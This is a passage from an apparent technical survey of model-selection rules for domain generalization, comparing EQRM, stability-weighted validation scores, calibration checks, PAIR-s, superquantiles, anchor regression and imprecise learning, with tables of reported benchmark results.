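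*Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) reports a more favourable result for EQRM on tissue images from the MIDOG22 dataset, which has five domains. With training-domain validation, EQRM had the highest accuracy of all the methods, 80.2%. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 75.2%. A method called RSC scored slightly higher, at 75.7%, and so did ERM with stain augmentation, which varies the stain colours of the training images. Unlike augmentation, EQRM needs only domain labels. According to the survey, these conclusions hold only for this dataset.

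Kolesnikov (2023), in *Wild-Tab*, tested EQRM on three datasets made up of tables of numbers. Two concern the power consumption of cargo ships, one simulated and one real, and the third concerns air temperature. Kolesnikov sampled α from 0.5 to 0.99, as in the DomainBed experiments, and tried 20 combinations of settings three times. *Wild-Tab* reports results for choosing among them by error on ID validation data and by error on OOD validation data. The table gives the mean absolute error on OOD test data, where lower is better.

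| Data | EQRM, OOD validation | ERM, OOD validation | EQRM, ID validation | ERM, ID validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ships (kW) | 950 | 932 | 1,098 | 1,022 |
| Real ships (kW) | 1,627 | 1,576 | 2,188 | 2,253 |
| Temperature (°C) | 1.761 | 1.741 | 1.791 | 1.803 |

EQRM was slightly worse than ERM on all three with OOD validation. With ID validation, it was slightly better on two, though the difference on the real ships was well within the variation between runs. Kolesnikov concluded that no method beat ERM by a significant margin.

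### Does α remove the need for validation data?

The Wild-Tab results directly test the remark by Teney and colleagues that quantile risk minimisation avoids relying on ID or OOD validation data, because the candidates were the same and only the validation data changed. EQRM depended on the choice of validation data about as much as ERM did. Switching from OOD to ID validation raised EQRM's error by 16% on the simulated ships, 34% on the real ones and 2% on temperature, and ERM's by 10%, 43% and 4%.

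That is what one would expect when α is tuned, because someone has to score the candidate values on some dataset, and anything misleading about that dataset distorts the scores. The remark is more plausible when the developer fixes α beforehand from a tolerance for failure, for example choosing 0.90 because one bad camera in ten is acceptable. On iWildCam, this choice would have cut the 0.90-quantile risk by a third relative to ERM, without using any data to pick α.

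Settings other than α were still chosen using data. For the WILDS experiments, Eastwood and colleagues searched over learning rates, and on the molecule data they also searched over batch sizes. They followed the WILDS guidelines for selection. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) notes that these guidelines suggest using separate labelled validation domains. The iWildCam models therefore probably benefited from labelled OOD data, although the choice of α did not.

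Further results on iWildCam show what might have happened if α had also been chosen using ID data. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

| Model | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.8 | 30.6 | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| EQRM, α = 0.25 | 18.3 | 11.4 | 54.3% | 58.3% |
| EQRM, α = 0.50 | 48.1 | 33.8 | 76.2% | 73.5% |
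| EQRM, α = 0.75 | 49.5 | 31.8 | 76.1% | 72.0% |
| EQRM, α = 0.90 | 48.6 | 32.9 | 77.1% | 73.3% |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 45.9 | 30.8 | 76.6% | 71.3% |

A developer choosing by ID macro F1 would pick ERM, which has the lowest OOD score of any model here apart from the failed EQRM model (α = 0.25). If the developer considered only EQRM models, they would pick α = 0.75, which scores two points below the best. Choosing by ID accuracy works much better, since it leads to α = 0.90, only 0.2 points below the best OOD accuracy. Either ID score would have ruled out α = 0.25, so ID validation can still catch a setting that has failed outright.

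The table also weakens one of the claims for EQRM. Eastwood and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by 5.5 points from ID to OOD data for ERM but by only 2.38 points on average for EQRM. That average includes the model with α = 0.25, which had low accuracy on both but happened to score four points higher on the OOD data. Without that model, the average drop for EQRM is 4.0 points.

α = 0.50 gave the best OOD macro F1, α = 0.90 the lowest mean risk and α = 0.99 the lowest 0.99-quantile risk. Anyone who tunes α therefore has to choose which of these measures matters. A developer who instead sets α from their tolerance for failure makes that choice before training, and can then use the same quantile of risk, measured on domains held out from training, to choose the learning rate. This is practical with hundreds of cameras, but not with the three training domains of a typical DomainBed dataset.

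## Scoring finished models on accuracy and stability together

Three training domains are too few to estimate a high quantile, but each may contain thousands of examples. A developer can therefore compare a model's behaviour across domains in more detail, for instance by checking its internal features or how closely its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Several selection rules combine such a measure with ordinary validation accuracy. They change the score used to rank the candidate models but not how the models are trained.

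### A small selection with invented numbers

Many of these rules are some version of

score = accuracy − r · instability,

where the developer sets the weight r and picks the model with the highest score. The table applies this score to five models. All the numbers are invented, and the last model gives the same answer for every input.

| Model | Accuracy | Instability | Score at r = 0.25 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 |
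|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 20 | **85** | 70 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 86 | 12 | 83 | **74** | 62 | 38 |
| 3 | 82 | 11 | 79.25 | 71 | 60 | 38 |
| 4 | 80 | 8 | 78 | 72 | **64** | 48 |
| Constant | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** |

Model 1 scores best when r is below 0.5, model 2 when r is between 0.5 and 1.5, and model 4 when r is between 1.5 and 3.75. Above 3.75, the constant model scores best even though it is useless, because its output never changes and so no model can be more stable.

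No other model beats model 3 on both measures, but model 3 never wins because it beats model 4 only when r is below 0.67 and model 2 only when r is above 4. A developer who wants a compromise like model 3 can instead set a minimum accuracy and pick the most stable model that meets it. This rule also depends on a number that someone has to choose. A minimum of 81 selects model 3, 85 selects model 2, and 50 selects the constant model.

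### Variation in a model's features

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, measure instability inside the network. Just before its final layer, the image network they use turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, called features. They define two quantities for a feature φ, using a distance ρ between distributions:

- **Variation** is the largest value of ρ( P_d(φ | y), P_d′(φ | y) ) over all labels y and all pairs of domains d and d′. It is low if examples with the same label produce similar feature values in every domain.
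- **Informativeness** is the smallest value of ρ( P_d(φ | y), P_d(φ | y′) ) over all domains d, averaged over pairs of different labels y and y′. It is high if the feature separates the labels in every domain.

The experiments use the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. On Colored MNIST, a feature that records only colour has a variation of 0.1 in training, because images with label 1 are red 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other. Its informativeness is 0.6. A feature that records only shape has a variation of 0 and an informativeness of 0.5.

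Low variation in training helps only if it continues elsewhere. Ye and colleagues express this assumption through an expansion function s, which limits how much variation can grow:

variation over all domains ≤ s(variation over the training domains).

The function s(x) must increase with x, be at least as large as x, and approach zero as x does. The inequality must hold for every feature whose informativeness reaches some minimum. Without that minimum, a useless feature that happened to be stable in training but not elsewhere could violate it. For Colored MNIST, the derived function multiplies variation by 8, because the agreement between colour and label differs by 10 percentage points between the training domains and by up to 80 once the test domain is included.

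They then bound the gap between a model's worst-domain loss over all domains and its worst-domain loss over the training domains. If the final layer is linear, the gap is at most a constant times s(V), where V is the largest variation of any weighted combination of the model's features. They also construct problems where the gap is at least a constant times s(V), so no general bound could be much tighter.

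Their selection algorithm is a simplified version of this theory:

1. For each candidate, estimate every feature's distribution in each domain and for each label, and compute the feature's variation.
2. Average the variations over all features to get V.
3. Measure the candidate's accuracy on held-out training-domain data.
4. Pick the candidate with the highest value of accuracy − r · V.

Averaging can miss instability that would count under the theory. For example, two features may each have the same distribution at every hospital, yet rise together at one hospital and move in opposite directions at another.

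The right r depends on the expansion function, which the developer doesn't know. Ye and colleagues therefore estimate r by dividing the standard deviation of the candidates' accuracies by the standard deviation of their variations. They include only candidates within ten points of the best accuracy, since very poor models would distort the ratio.

This weighting treats a typical difference in accuracy as worth exactly as much as a typical difference in variation. If there are only two candidates, one more accurate and the other more stable, the estimated weight always produces a tie. The weight also depends on which models are in the pool. For models 1 to 4 in the invented example, the weight is 0.87, which selects model 2. Adding a fifth model with an accuracy of 85 and an instability of 40 lowers the weight to 0.30, although that model scores far too low to be selected itself. The rule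 then becomes less cautious and selects model 1, the least stable of the original four.

Ye and colleagues tested the rule on three image datasets with four domains each, leaving out one domain at a time. For each of the 12 cases they trained 200 models using ERM, CORAL, GroupDRO, IRM and inter-domain Mixup, which trains on blends of examples from different domains. They pooled all 200 models before selecting one.

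| Dataset | OOD accuracy, picked by validation accuracy | OOD accuracy, picked by their rule | Gain on each unseen domain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.91% | 86.57% | 3.52, 1.32, 0.66, 1.14 |
| OfficeHome | 67.09% | 68.09% | 3.91, −0.49, 0.48, 0.06 |
| VLCS | 75.69% | 76.32% | 0.35, 2.15, 0, 0 |

The rule did better in nine cases, picked the same model in two, and did worse in one, OfficeHome's clip art, where it scored 55.07% against 55.56%. More than half of the total gain comes from two domains, the art images in PACS and in OfficeHome. Each entry comes from a single choice from one pool, so the table doesn't show how much retraining the candidates would change the gains.

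### Distance between domains

Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* that a developer can't minimise both classification risk and the discrepancy between domains. They hold the classifier fixed and consider the part of the model that turns inputs into features. They define T(Δ) as the smallest possible discrepancy between seen and unseen domains when the risk on the seen domains is at most Δ. The discrepancy is a distance between the domains' joint distributions of labels and features.

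They prove that T never rises as Δ increases, and that its curve is convex. Allowing a higher risk adds possible models without removing any, so the smallest discrepancy can only fall or stay the same. For convexity, they mix two solutions and show that the mixture's discrepancy lies on or below the straight line between theirs.

However, a curve that never rises may be flat. If all the domains are identical, the discrepancy is zero at every risk level, so there is no trade-off. The theorem describes the shape of a trade-off where one exists, but it doesn't prove Lyu and colleagues' claim that the two minima are incompatible.

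Their rule picks the model with the lowest value of

β(1 − α) · classification risk + α · domain discrepancy.

(This α is a weight and is unrelated to the α of quantile risk minimisation.) They measure risk by cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. They measure discrepancy by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of feature values and is near zero when their distributions are similar. Since the unseen domain isn't available, they can only compare the training domains with one another.

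They set β to 1 because the two terms were on a similar scale when training was stable, and α to 0.2 because they considered classification more important. Values of α from 0.1 to 0.3 gave similar results. Before scoring, they sorted the checkpoints for each group of settings by validation loss and kept only those between the 5th and 50th percentiles, which excluded the models with the lowest loss.

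Lyu and colleagues compared this score with training-domain validation for 12 training methods. The averages in the table are over those methods.

| Dataset | Methods that improved | Average OOD accuracy, standard validation | Average OOD accuracy, combined score | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 of 12 | 84.4% | 84.0% | Mixup, 2.0 points | CDANN, 4.4 points |
| VLCS | 8 of 12 | 78.0% | 78.5% | IRM, 3.2 points | RSC, 2.5 points |
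| Colored MNIST, reversed domain | 9 of 12 | 10.2% | 11.4% | V-REx, 5.4 points | MMD training, 0.5 points |

On PACS, choosing models by the combined score improved most of the methods but lowered average accuracy, because the losses were larger than the gains. CDANN, which trains features that a second network can't use to tell the domains apart, was the most accurate method under standard validation, at 86.4%, but averaged 82.0% under the combined score.

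The Colored MNIST results remain far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because MMD compares features without regard to labels. The two labels are about equally common, so roughly half the images are red in both training domains, however strongly colour predicts the label. A model that uses only colour therefore has almost no discrepancy between the domains, and its lower risk gives it the better score. Ye and colleagues' variation measure compares only examples with the same label, so it detects that colour predicts the label more strongly in one domain than in the other.

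### Calibration in every domain

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. For example, 90% of the patients it gives a 90% probability of illness should be ill. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder et al., 2021) proposes checking this separately in each domain. If 85% of those patients are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the features behind the prediction are related to illness differently at the two hospitals, and the model may be relying on a spurious feature.

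Wald and colleagues prove that calibration in every training domain rules out spurious features in some simple models. In one case, the stable features have the same Gaussian distribution for a given label in every domain, while the spurious features have a mean and covariance that change between domains. A linear classifier that is calibrated in more than twice as many domains as there are spurious features must give those features zero weight, unless the domains line up in an unusual way. Ten spurious features would therefore require at least 21 domains. Wald and colleagues regard the theory as motivation for their methods, not a full justification, because it covers only linear models and assumes unlimited data.

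To select a model, the developer sets a minimum validation accuracy and then follows three steps:

1. Recalibrate each candidate with isotonic regression, which adjusts its probabilities without reversing their order. Otherwise the rule could reject a good model just because its probabilities needed correcting.
2. Compute each candidate's expected calibration error (ECE) in every training domain. This is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies, and the rule averages it over domains.
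3. Among the candidates that reach the minimum accuracy, pick the one with the lowest average ECE.

Wald and colleagues tested the rule on Colored MNIST with 300 networks, 100 trained with each of ERM, IRM and their own calibration-based method. Across all the networks, average ECE had a correlation of −0.92 with OOD accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the penalty that IRM uses in training. Choosing by validation accuracy gave a model with 85.43% accuracy in training and 10.96% in the test domain, while the model chosen by the calibration rule had 64.98% accuracy in the test domain.

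The developer had to set the minimum accuracy below 75% to get the better result. With a higher minimum, test accuracy dropped sharply towards the result of ordinary validation. The shape model's accuracy is 75%, but a developer with real data wouldn't know that figure. A developer who saw candidates reaching 85% might reasonably set the minimum at 80% and get a model that relies on colour.

The study also reports large gains on WILDS datasets, but those come from recalibrating or further training the models, so they don't test selection.

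Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, apply a similar idea, without a recalibration step, to the checkpoints of a single training run. They keep the checkpoints whose validation accuracy is within 0.5 points of the best and compute two errors for each. The first is the negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability, and the second is a calibration error averaged over classes. They rescale each error so that the best eligible checkpoint gets 0 and the worst gets 1, then pick the checkpoint whose larger rescaled error is lowest.

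They chose the two errors and the 0.5-point tolerance using PACS, then tested the rule on 360 training runs on OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. The rule improved all the probability measures they report on the target domains, compared with choosing by validation accuracy. Target accuracy rose by 0.21 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.50, so the rule may not improve accuracy. Including the PACS runs, it lowered target accuracy by at least one point in 14% of cases.

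Without the accuracy requirement, the rule can select a model that is almost always wrong. When Liu and colleagues selected by ECE alone on OfficeHome, they got the checkpoint from step 0, before any training on the task, in 94.4% of runs. The selected checkpoints averaged 2.55% accuracy on the target. Much like the constant model in the invented example, a model that spreads its probability over dozens of classes can be well calibrated, because its confidence and accuracy are both low.

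A tight accuracy requirement prevents this but also limits which models the rule can select. On Colored MNIST, the shape model is ten points less accurate in training than the colour model, so a tolerance of 0.5 points would exclude it regardless of its calibration.

### Using the training penalty as a score

During training, methods such as IRM and V-REx compute a penalty for unstable behaviour. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers should use this penalty again when selecting a model. Validation accuracy corresponds to the ordinary loss, so selecting on accuracy alone can undo the penalty's effect.

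They treat the losses as competing objectives. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model is at least as good on every objective and better on one. There are usually many such models, and the developer has to state a preference among them. Their selection rule, PAIR-s, computes

score = (p₀L₀ + p₁L₁ + … + p_mL_m) / (p₀ + p₁ + … + p_m),

where L₀ is the ordinary loss, the other L's are the penalties and the p's are the preference weights. The rule is meant to find models with small penalties whose ordinary loss is still acceptable.

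Ideally, each weight would be one divided by the desired model's corresponding loss, but nobody knows those losses in advance. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating upper limits for them from earlier training records, then giving the penalties slightly more weight. The developer also has to use validation accuracy to remove unreliable runs, and discard the first steps of each run because an untrained model can have a small penalty. The scores can also be noisy, because the recorded losses come from small batches of training data.

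Chen and colleagues criticise fixed weighted sums as training objectives because some Pareto-optimal models don't minimise the sum under any weights. PAIR-s is also a weighted sum for a given set of weights, so it can fail to select such a model, as happened with model 3 in the invented example.

PAIR-s was compared with training-domain validation on Colored MNIST and TerraIncognita. On Colored MNIST, selecting IRM models with PAIR-s instead of training-domain validation raised accuracy in the reversed domain from 9.9% to 24.2%. When each of the other two domains was the unseen one, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 67.4% and from 72.6% to 64.8%.

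The rule can go wrong on real photographs, as it does on TerraIncognita. The table gives IRM's results on this dataset, with each camera location in turn as the unseen domain.

| Unseen location | Picked by validation accuracy | Picked with PAIR-s |
|---|---|---|
| L100 | 48.4% | 40.4% |
| L38 | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| L43 | 55.4% | 48.8% |
| L46 | 40.1% | 37.0% |
| Average | 44.9% | 41.1% |

Chen and colleagues count this as a 1.4-point improvement because they compare the lowest accuracy in each column (35.6% and 37.0%). The new choice was less accurate at three of the four locations, by up to eight points. PAIR-s worked much better with a method called Fishr, where accuracy rose slightly at every location. On PACS, PAIR-s raised the lowest accuracy by 0.6 to 2.2 points for the four methods tested, but those experiments used validation data from the test domain, so they don't show what a developer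 without target labels would gain.

### A test on datasets that didn't shape the rule

The inventor of a selection rule can keep adjusting it until it works on familiar benchmarks. To avoid this, *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* designs its rule on two datasets and tests it unchanged on two others. The rule compares training settings using only a model's accuracy in each domain, so it needs no access to the model's features or probabilities.

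An earlier experiment in the same study scored each setting by giving equal weight to its mean accuracy and its worst accuracy over the held-out training domains. With the study's main search method, target accuracy was 0.12 points lower on PACS and 0.34 points lower on product reviews than with ordinary validation on pooled data. Only the difference on product reviews was clearly distinguishable from zero.

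The later rule starts with 64 settings, keeps the 16 that do best in ordinary validation, and scores those by leave-one-domain-out validation. It then picks the setting with the highest

mean accuracy − standard deviation of accuracy over the held-out domains.

In the Gaussian form of quantile risk minimisation, subtracting one standard deviation corresponds to α ≈ 0.84.

The final test covered 14 unseen domains, four from TerraIncognita and ten from another image dataset, SVIRO. With the two datasets weighted equally, the rule improved accuracy by 0.10 points (95% interval −0.69 to 0.96). It did better than ordinary validation on five domains and worse on nine, with results ranging from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3 points.

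The rule had worked as intended on the training domains, where all 14 settings it chose had a better stability score than the setting ordinary validation picked. But the comparison is harder to interpret because in 11 of the 14 cases, which setting did better depended on the random seed for the final training run.

Chosen settings that ordinary validation had ranked 2nd to 8th won five times and lost three times, while those ranked 9th to 16th lost all six times. This pattern emerged only after the test, so it justifies trying shorter shortlists on new data but does not show that they work.

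### Stable in training, unstable elsewhere

All these rules assume that a model stable over the training domains will stay stable in the next one. Ye and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails and the failure can't be detected from the training data. In all the training domains, every image with label 0 has a red background and every image with label 1 has a blue one. The colours are swapped in every other domain. A model that uses only the background is perfectly accurate and stable in training, so the rules wouldn't penalise it however heavily they weighted stability. No expansion function exists for this problem, because the variation in background colour within each label is zero across the training domains and reaches the maximum when the other domains are included.

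Liu and colleagues prove a more general limit. Suppose two candidate models give different answers for some input. A target domain could consist of that input alone, with either model's answer as the correct label. The training data are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only those data can't be sure of picking the best model in both. This applies to ordinary validation too. One rule can be better than another only for some range of plausible shifts, and the developer has to judge whether the new domain falls within that range.

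That judgement is harder with few domains. With three training domains, Ye and colleagues' rule calculates each feature's variation from only three comparisons between domains, however many images the domains contain.

### Choosing the weight

Choosing the weight by validation accuracy on the training domains would always give a weight of zero, for the same reason as with training penalties. Lyu and colleagues expect the best values to differ between datasets and leave how to choose them as an open problem.

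A developer could instead reuse a weight that worked on other datasets. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* tests this idea with ten rules, consisting of ordinary validation and nine variants of the mean-minus-deviation score with different shortlists and penalties. Each of four datasets was assigned the rule that had done best on the other three. Compared with ordinary validation, the assigned rules changed accuracy by −1.86 points on VLCS, +0.20 on OfficeHome, +0.21 on TerraIncognita and −0.25 on SVIRO, an average loss of 0.43 points. Four datasets are too few to show that reusing a weight never works, and most of the loss comes from VLCS. In the earlier experiment, reducing the weight on the worst domain turned the small loss on PACS into a gain of 0.31 points but increased the loss on product reviews to 0.41.

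A minimum accuracy is easier to set than a weight because it is in units the developer understands. A developer might decide, for example, to give up at most one point of accuracy on familiar data. Liu and colleagues found that tolerances of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 point all left average target accuracy within 0.1 points of ordinary validation, so a small tolerance seems to do little harm on average. But a tolerance of 0.5 points leaves only about four of the 51 checkpoints in each run to choose from. A developer who suspects a strong spurious feature would need a much larger tolerance, and can't work out how large from the training domains alone.

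## Other adjustable balances between average and bad-case performance

A weight that trades accuracy against stability is hard to set, partly because it has no meaning outside its formula. Some other methods let people choose how cautious a model should be through a setting they can relate to the world, such as the size of a shift or the longest acceptable delay.

| Method | What someone sets | What the setting means | What they need to know |
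|---|---|---|---|
| Superquantile | α | Minimise the average risk over the worst 1 − α share of domains | How much failures in bad domains matter |
| Anchor regression | γ | Protect against shifts up to √γ times as large as those in training | How large future shifts can be |
| Imprecise learning | λ, after training | The same as α in the superquantile | How cautious to be at one particular site |
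| Quantile learn-then-test | A limit, a quantile and an error probability | Accept only models that demonstrably keep the quantile within the limit | What performance is acceptable |

### The superquantile

The superquantile, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk, is the average risk in the domains beyond the α-quantile:

SQ_α(f) = E[ R_d(f) | R_d(f) ≥ q_α(f) ], with d drawn from Q.

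This formula applies to risks that vary continuously. With a finite list of domains, the superquantile averages over exactly the worst 1 − α share, so a domain on the boundary may get only part of its weight. The superquantile equals the average risk at α = 0 and approaches the worst-case risk as α approaches 1.

In the earlier example at α = 0.9, a model with a risk of 0.30 in 90% of domains and 5 in the rest beat a model with a risk of 0.31 everywhere. The superquantile reverses this ranking because it is 5 for the first model and 0.31 for the second.

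The two measures also give different rankings of models A and B from the five-domain example, where A is good in four domains and very poor in the fifth. The table uses the observed risks without smoothing.

| α | Quantile, A | Quantile, B | Superquantile, A | Superquantile, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.450 | 0.465 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.517 | 0.470 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.625 | 0.475 |
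| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.900 | 0.480 |

Choosing by the quantile selects A until α passes 0.8, while choosing by the superquantile selects B once α passes 0.26. The quantile is a sensible measure if each hospital tries out the model and rejects it when it does badly, because the size of the failure then hardly matters. The superquantile fits better if hospitals will use the model regardless, because every extra error then does harm.

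The disagreement disappears if the developer fits a Gaussian distribution to the risks. The superquantile is then

μ + σ · φ(z)/(1 − α), where z = Φ⁻¹(α)

and φ is the standard normal density. At α = 0.9 this is about μ + 1.75σ, the same as the Gaussian quantile at α ≈ 0.96. Switching to the superquantile therefore only relabels the setting, unless the developer estimates the tail in a way that allows its shape to differ between models.

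The superquantile is also harder to bound from data. Enough independent domains give an upper limit on a quantile, whatever the shape of the distribution. However many domains there are, they give no such limit on the superquantile unless the loss has a maximum, as an error rate does. Without a maximum, a sample of any size can miss a rare domain with an enormous risk.

### Reweighting domains, with GroupDRO at one end

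Eastwood and colleagues use a known duality result to connect the superquantile to distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst average loss over a set of possible distributions. The superquantile equals the highest average risk possible from reweighting the domains when no domain's weight increases by more than a factor of 1/(1 − α).

With m equally weighted domains, each weight can therefore be at most 1/(m(1 − α)). For model A at α = 0.6, the maximum weight is 0.5. The worst reweighting puts half the weight on the domain with a risk of 0.90 and half on the one with 0.35, which gives an average risk of 0.625, as in the table.

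At α = 0, no domain's weight can rise above an equal share, so the superquantile is the plain average. With m domains, once α reaches 1 − 1/m, all the weight can go on the worst domain. Minimising the superquantile is then the same as GroupDRO, and raising α further makes no difference. This threshold is 0.8 for five domains and about 0.67 for three.

Reweighting can't produce a risk above the worst one observed. On Colored MNIST, even the colour model's worst training error is below the shape model's, so a developer using the superquantile without smoothing would pick the colour model at every α. The Gaussian quantile switches to the shape model at high α only because it extrapolates beyond the observed risks.

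### Anchor regression

Anchor regression measures caution by the size of the shifts a model should withstand. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Anchor regression* for linear models that predict a number. The developer names an anchor, a recorded variable such as the hospital or the date, which may influence the rest of the data but isn't influenced by it. The model needs the anchor only during training.

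For a model with coefficients b, the prediction error on one example is e = Y − Xᵀb. Let ē be the part of this error that a linear regression on the anchor can explain. If the anchor is the hospital, ē is the average error at that hospital, with overestimates and underestimates cancelling out. Anchor regression minimises

E[(e − ē)²] + γ · E[ē²].

At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the squared error, so the result is ordinary least squares. A larger γ pushes the average error at every hospital towards zero. As γ grows without limit, the method becomes instrumental-variables regression, which recovers the causal coefficients if the anchor affects Y only through X.

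Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear causal model, this objective equals the highest expected squared error over a set of shifts. A shift v adds a constant to some of the variables, and the change carries through to everything they affect. The set contains every v for which

vvᵀ ⪯ γ · M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ,

where A is the anchor, M holds its direct effects on the other variables, and ⪯ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. In other words, γ covers shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the data during training, up to about √γ times as far.

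In one of their examples, the anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability and H is a hidden variable that affects both X and Y:

X = A + H + N_X
Y = X + 2H + N_Y

H and the two noise terms have mean zero and variance 1. For a model that predicts bX, the objective works out as

γ(1 − b)² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1,

which is lowest at b = (γ + 4)/(γ + 2). If A is replaced by a fixed shift t in new data, the model's risk is the same expression with t² in place of γ.

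| Shift t | Least squares (γ = 1, b = 1.67) | Anchor regression (γ = 5, b = 1.29) | Causal model (γ → ∞, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1 (as in training) | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| 1.8 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5.00 |
| 2.24 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5.00 |

With γ = 5, the model has the lowest possible worst-case risk for shifts of up to √5 ≈ 2.24. It beats least squares for shifts above 1.48 and the causal model for shifts below 3.46, but its risk on data like the training data is about 12% higher than that of least squares.

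γ also has an interpretation as a quantile. If X, Y and the anchor are jointly Gaussian, and each value of the anchor counts as a domain, the objective equals the α-quantile risk when γ is the α-quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Minimising the 0.9-quantile then requires γ = 2.71, and the 0.95-quantile 3.84. On this scale γ = 5 corresponds to α ≈ 0.975, and even ordinary least squares corresponds to α ≈ 0.68.

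### When someone could know γ in advance

A user could set γ before seeing new data if they knew how far a quantity can shift relative to its shifts in training. Suppose a laboratory reading averaged one unit above normal at half the training hospitals and one unit below at the rest, and a calibration standard keeps every hospital's average within two units of normal. Setting γ = 4 would then cover the permitted range. A developer can't find such a limit in the training data, though a laboratory manager may know it.

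Even then, γ protects only against the kinds of shift that the anchor produced in training. Data from three hospitals can show at most two directions of shift, and a new type of scanner may move the data in a third. γ also doesn't protect against changes in noise. In the earlier linear example, hospitals differ only in how noisy the laboratory reading is, and all the variables have mean zero. Every model's average error is therefore zero at every hospital, so the penalty is zero and anchor regression gives the ordinary least-squares model for any γ.

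Increasing γ isn't guaranteed to bring anchor regression to the causal model either. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives an example with two environments in which it doesn't, however large γ becomes, and proposes an alternative penalty.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues don't recommend using the chi-squared formula to set γ on real data, which are rarely Gaussian. They suggest choosing a quantile α, such as 0.9, holding out whole levels of the anchor, and picking the γ with the lowest α-quantile risk on the held-out levels. The user therefore still has to choose α, and also has to tune γ on held-out domains.

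They tested anchor regression on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., predicting rentals from the weather and treating each day as a level of the anchor. The best γ for the 0.9-quantile of daily error was about 2, fairly close to the theoretical 2.71. It lowered that quantile by 10% compared with least squares, but they seem to have picked γ on the same held-out data they used to measure the gain, so the 10% figure is probably slightly too high. The tuning procedure suits this dataset unusually well because its two years of data cover about 730 days, far more than the number of hospitals in most medical datasets.

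In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test of anchor regression on the records of 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases on three continents. They predicted circulatory failure, kidney injury and two related blood measurements. For most of the study they kept three unusual databases out of training, including one from a children's hospital in China. Anchor regression improved predictions on unseen databases, most clearly on those least similar to the training data.

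They also extended the method to boosted decision trees, a common choice for such records. The guarantee about shifts of a given size doesn't hold for these models, so γ no longer measures shift size and is just a penalty weight.

### Leaving the choice until deployment

The person who knows how cautious a model should be may not be the one who trains it. In *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) give the example of an engineer who trains a model on data from European hospitals without knowing where doctors will use it. They propose training a single model that covers every level of caution and letting the doctor or other operator choose the level later.

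The model takes a second input, λ, between 0 and 1. For each λ, it should minimise the superquantile of risk at that level, which is the average risk at λ = 0 and the worst-case risk at λ = 1. In a neural network, λ adjusts the internal layers, so the same network can rely on different features at different values of λ.

Training has to improve all these versions together. Singh and colleagues' algorithm, imprecise risk optimisation (IRO), repeats four steps:

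1. Draw several values of λ from a distribution.
2. For each value, compute the model's risks on the training domains with that λ as input, and take their superquantile at level λ.
3. Adjust the distribution over λ to make the average gradient of these superquantiles as short as possible.
4. Change the model's weights slightly in the direction opposite to this average gradient.

The third step works because the shortest average of a set of gradients, unless it is zero, points at least partly in the same direction as every gradient in the set. A small enough step in the opposite direction therefore lowers the superquantile at every λ. Once the shortest average is zero, no small step lowers the superquantile at some λ without raising it at others, and training stops. In practice the algorithm uses a sample of λ values, so this holds only approximately.

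A simpler method gives every λ equal weight throughout training. Singh and colleagues object that equal weighting is itself a preference that the engineer has no grounds to impose. But they prove that if the model is flexible enough to be optimal at every λ, any weighting that covers every λ leads to the same solution. The argument for IRO therefore depends on how it performs with real models, which have limited flexibility.

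They measure this by maximum regret, the largest gap, over all λ, between a model's superquantile and that of a model trained for that λ alone. On simulated data with 250 training domains, maximum regret was 6.18 for a model trained on average risk, 2.01 for one trained on worst-case risk and 0.87 for IRO. On the bicycle data, with the first year's four seasons as training domains and the second year's as test domains, the figures were 4.81, 0.66 and 0.42 respectively, and equal weighting scored 0.72.

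The most informative experiment uses a version of Colored MNIST with ten training domains. In seven of them, at most 14% of red images have label 1. In the other three, the shares are 58%, 70% and 99%. The table gives test accuracy in three new domains.

| Share of red images with label 1 | ERM | EQRM | Equal weighting | IRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.1% | 67.8% | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| 50% | 59.2% | 69.1% | 63.1% | 69.5% |
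| 100% | 28.3% | 72.1% | 68.3% | 70.3% |

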